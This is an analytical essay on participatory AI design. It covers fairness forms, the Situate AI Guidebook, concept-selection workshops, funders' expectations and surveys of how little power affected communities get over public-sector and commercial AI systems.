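A more serious objection is that these tools may do harm by making poor practice look respectable. Pandey and Saxena (2026) suggest how this could happen in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, which analyzes 22 documents about three public sector cases, including a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They argue that agencies record public participation in forms they can count and file, such as attendance figures and coded comments. A demand to abandon the system doesn't fit those forms, so it is left out of the record, and the agency can still truthfully say that it consulted the community. Pandey and Saxena think stronger legal requirements would not be enough to prevent this, because officials would still have to document their compliance.

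The argument is about public participation, but it also applies to fairness tools. A completed fairness form records that a team considered fairness, and a company could show it to a regulator even if nobody had changed the product. Better tools could make this worse, because a polished report is more convincing than a hasty one.

The best reply is that the likely alternative to extra questions on the privacy form was no questions at all, since the data scientist's company had already refused a separate fairness checklist several times. Leaving the questions out would not have given anyone the power to stop a launch, and the data scientist would have had fewer allies in seeking that power. Written answers can also help critics inside the company, who can compare what a team promised with what it released.

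I find no such excuse for leaders who could pay for a proper review and choose a questionnaire instead.

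## Why involve people before deciding what to build?

Most fairness work begins after someone has approved a product. Holstein and his collaborators think this is often too late to start listening to the people the product will affect.

### The case for starting early

Some harms come from problem formulation, when a team decides what its model should predict. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) describes a public agency whose leaders asked for a model to help decide whom to investigate for fraud. The employees who would have built it tried to talk the leaders out of it because they expected many false alarms, and a fraud investigation is highly intrusive.

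False alarms are hard to avoid when fraud is rare. In an invented example, an agency has 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its model catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 10% of the honest claims, or 990 people. The agency therefore investigates 1,080 people, and 92% of them have done nothing wrong.

Later fixes often cannot remove this kind of harm. A de-biasing algorithm could make the 10% error rate equal across ethnic groups, but 92% of the people under investigation would still be innocent. A better model would help, though the agency may not have the data to train one. Early on, the agency could still choose another task, such as finding people who are entitled to benefits but haven't claimed them.

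Deployed systems also become hard to change, as Holstein said in the informal student interview, which probably took place around 2022. He sees "an opportunity to redirect technology development during these early phases," when only a few hospitals or agencies are trying out a kind of system. By then, some teams have already built something. The guidebook argues that within a single project, teams grow reluctant to consider alternatives once they have invested in an idea.

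Agencies do sometimes abandon tools. Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using a fraud detection system called MiDAS after realizing that more than 90% of its fraud flags were false. By then, it had used the system for over two years, affecting hundreds of thousands of people. That delay is a better argument for involving people early than the claim that bad systems can never be removed.

Careful experts might reject the fraud model on their own, so none of this proves that a team has to involve anyone else. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for participation: it may lead to better results, and people may have a right to help shape what affects them. Holstein's papers mostly rely on the first. For example, the guidebook cites decades of failed decision aids in medicine, some of which addressed problems that clinicians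 did not have. Asking clinicians first could have prevented that.

### Comparing ideas before building one

In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tried to bring ethical questions into concept selection, when a team chooses among possible AI products before developing any of them. The title comes from the designer Bill Buxton's contrast between making the right thing and making the thing right.

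The researchers carried out three "design experiments." In this kind of research, an experiment is any deliberate step designers take to understand a situation better, and it needs no control group. The researchers first collected methods that designers, engineers and businesses use to choose among options, and concluded that a team should compare ideas side by side and get through 10 to 20 of them within two hours. They then designed their own materials and tested them in 13 formal pilots. In early pilots, a team could spend an hour on a single idea.

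The last experiment was a probe study, in which researchers disturb people's usual practice to see how they react. Fifteen AI professionals in four teams played employees of a fictional education company in 90-minute online workshops. The invitations did not mention ethics, which made it less likely that only people especially interested in ethics would sign up.

Each participant first read short cards describing three ideas. The cards listed who would pay for each product, who would use it, who else it would affect and what data it needed. Participants then spent 15 minutes alone rating the ideas as high, medium or low on 15 questions about benefits and about four kinds of risk: financial, technical, ethical, and the risk that users would reject the product. The team had 10 minutes to discuss disagreements and place each idea on a grid of risk against benefit, then repeated the exercise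 with three more ideas.

The researchers mixed the ethical questions in with the business ones. They put harm to users and other people under the question of whether anyone would want the product, biased errors under whether the company could build it, and harm to society under whether the company could afford it.

All four teams placed two ideas in the worst position on the grid. One would grade teachers using classroom video, test scores and other data, and the other would watch pupils' faces and eyes for signs of cheating. The teams generally favored an AI career counselor and a programming assistant. They agreed quickly about risks but argued about benefits, often asking "but benefits for whom?" An essay grader, for instance, would help teachers, but someone else would pay for it. Some participants improved the ideas without being asked. One suggested that the essay grader show teachers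 example essays for comparison instead of giving scores.

Jung and colleagues report that participants were strongly receptive to discussing ethics at this stage. This is encouraging because it suggests that AI professionals can raise serious objections within minutes when prompted, but it does not show that a company would give up a profitable idea. Participants had no budget or project of their own at stake. The researchers also drew on a database of AI incidents for the riskier ideas, so the worst ones may have been easy to spot. Without a comparison group, it is unclear whether the teams would have agreed just as well without the cards and the grid.

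The participants gave the best reason for doubt. Most had no part in choosing new products at work, and the few who did said that board members or investors often overrode their decisions in favor of ambitious, risky ideas.

*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* describes cards that a University of Washington group made to prompt designers to set values against possible harms. The group first tested the cards as a separate website with 30 designers, who valued the content but found it awkward to leave their usual software. The group then moved the cards into an online whiteboard that designers already used and tested them with 12 more. Both projects recruited professionals, who had to imagine what teachers, pupils or other affected people would think.

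### A process that can end in refusal

The Situate AI Guidebook is for public agencies deciding whether to develop or adopt an AI tool. Kawakami and her colleagues designed it over eight months with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers or analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates. Some of the advocates' organizations support parents harmed by the child welfare system. Participants suggested questions that an agency should discuss before going ahead, then commented on questions from earlier participants. The guidebook's first version has 132 questions.

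| Topic | Questions | Example, in shortened form |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | What evidence is there that the problem exists and that technology could help? |
| Society and law | 38 | Can the people affected take legal action? |
| Data and modeling | 18 | Has the meaning of the data changed over time? |
| Organizational governance | 24 | Who would ideally monitor the tool, and who actually will? |

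An agency considering the fraud model would appoint a facilitator, who would choose topics and invite people to a workshop. There, developers could explain the false alarms, caseworkers could describe what an investigation does to a family, and lawyers could say whether someone wrongly accused would have any remedy. The facilitator would then write a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any unfinished tasks and the main counterarguments. If the group recommended against the model, leaders could drop it before paying anyone to build it. The agency would publish the report either way, hold public meetings and accept anonymous comments online.

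But the leaders who wanted the model could ignore the recommendation. In the original design, everyone at the workshop had to agree on a recommendation before the project could move forward, which would have given each person something close to a veto. The researchers dropped this requirement after participants said it might be impractical and unnecessary.

Community members also have a weaker position than employees. The facilitator can invite them to the workshop on society and law, but the guidebook is meant for agency staff, and the public meetings come after the recommendation. One advocate complained that agencies tend to put off community involvement until "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created." Under the guidebook, the public can see the report before a tool is built, but officials may already have made up their minds by then.

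Employees may not feel free to speak either. One frontline worker wanted attendance to be compulsory because busy colleagues would skip a voluntary meeting and those who came might not represent the rest. That worker and another suggested that frontline staff meet separately before presenting their views to managers. The researchers acknowledge that the guidebook does not yet adequately address differences in power.

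The project's page, *Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), describes the first version as a work in progress. The agencies were still planning pilots when the paper appeared, so the paper contains no example of an agency using the guidebook to reject a proposal.

### Who sets the goals and the measures

Even a meeting held before development may come too late if the grant paying for the project already requires AI. In *Funding AI for Good* (2026), Lin, Kawakami and colleagues examined 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements from 23 funders, including technology companies, foundations and government agencies. The documents covered about $410 million in funding for projects using AI or data for social purposes such as public health. Hongjin Lin of Harvard led the study, and Holstein was fourth of five authors.

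Funders often described success in terms of technical products, although some also asked whether communities would benefit. With a few exceptions, they expected teams to consult communities only in the later stages, when people could comment on the project but not change its scope. Lin and colleagues studied only what funders wrote, so some funded teams may have involved communities more than funders expected. Still, applicants have an incentive to propose what a funding call describes. The researchers want funders to pay for building relationships and for maintenance after launch, and to involve communities in designing the calls.

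Somebody also has to decide how to measure success. The system for grading teachers relied partly on a score for their "commitment to the community." An administrator might count attendance at school events, while teachers might prefer to count evenings spent helping pupils who have fallen behind. If teachers have no say in that choice, a later fairness audit may find equal scores across groups on a measure that most teachers reject.

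Kawakami, Holstein and ten others organized a tutorial, "AI Measurement as a Stakeholder-Engaged Design Practice," at the 2025 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Kawakami's CV also lists a $75,000 award from Google in 2024 for work on involving people early in the design of AI measurements. Her related paper with Holstein and Haiyi Zhu, "AI Measurement as a Participatory Design Practice," was under review in 2026. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no public version, so there are no results to assess yet.

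### How little power participants usually get

Inviting people to take part can harm them. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing" and of projects that exploit the communities they involve. In their 2022 version, they distinguish participation as work, such as labeling images for a model; as consultation, such as attending a feedback session; and as justice, which requires a lasting relationship in which people share power.

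Sloane and colleagues also criticize the field's preference for methods that work at scale regardless of context. This criticism partly applies to the guidebook, which gives every agency the same list of questions, though each can choose the ones that suit it. In the guidebook's favor, the co-design sessions produced a question about the costs, risks and effort that an agency would be asking community members to take on.

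Delgado and colleagues measured how much influence participants had in 80 published AI projects that used participatory methods.

| What participants could help shape | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| The user interface | 80 |
| The system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| The model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Whether to use AI at all | 0 |

In 68 of the projects, researchers collected people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys and interviews, and in 57 of those they did so only once. Only three projects involved community members from start to finish. One researcher admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours," but argued that this was better than nothing.

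The zero in the table overstates the problem somewhat. Delgado and colleagues included only papers about designing an AI system, so a project that participants stopped at the outset would probably not appear. But their interviews suggest the restriction is real. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports that laws had required some public agencies to use risk assessment tools, so people there could discuss how to use the tool but not whether to have one.

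*Participatory AI* (2025), a set of Scandinavian case studies, includes a more hopeful example. Discussions with participants led the Wikinsert project team to reject automation and so avoid developing features that people did not want. The participants changed what the AI would do without rejecting the project. The study also concludes that early participation reduces later costs, but case studies can't show what the same projects would have cost without it.

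Companies seem to involve affected people even less. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Of the respondents, 58% had involved typical users. Only 11% had involved affected people who weren't users, although 32% said their system affected such people. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. None of the interviewees had worked out a system's objectives together with its intended users or other affected people. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want."

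The survey respondents are not a representative sample of the industry. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They could not filter directly for AI practitioners, so they used screening questions. But the interviewees were probably more sympathetic to participation than most, which makes it more striking that none of them had set objectives jointly.

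### A say or a veto

A company that asks its designers and data scientists to rate the teacher-grading system is consulting employees, while one that asks teachers is consulting affected people. Teachers have a veto only if their refusal stops the system. Participatory design, in the strict sense, requires the people affected to help make the decisions, not just be consulted. Jung's workshops let practitioners judge ideas on other people's behalf, and the guidebook gives some affected people a chance to be heard, but neither gives a community the power to refuse.

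Holstein's collaborators reply to some of these criticisms. The guidebook suggests that agencies may need new policies to make discussions between unequal groups work, and Jung and colleagues want companies to give product teams a larger say in choosing what to build. Lin and colleagues would involve communities before a project exists. These proposals would bring more people into the discussion, and sooner, but officials, executives and funders would still make the final decision.

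There are good reasons not to give every affected group a veto. In child welfare, parents under investigation and their children may want opposite things, and one researcher told Delgado and colleagues that the law does not let children decide at all. Refusing a tool also has a downside if the existing service is poor. Some participants in Jung's workshops defended the AI career counselor because human counselors often give students little help.

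The case for a veto is strongest when a system singles out one group and offers it little in return, as the teacher-grading system would. Teachers may also have a union that can bargain for a veto, and participatory design grew out of workplace labor organizing. Parents facing a child welfare investigation have much less bargaining power, so consulting them early may do little for them unless a law or policy requires the agency to act on what they say.
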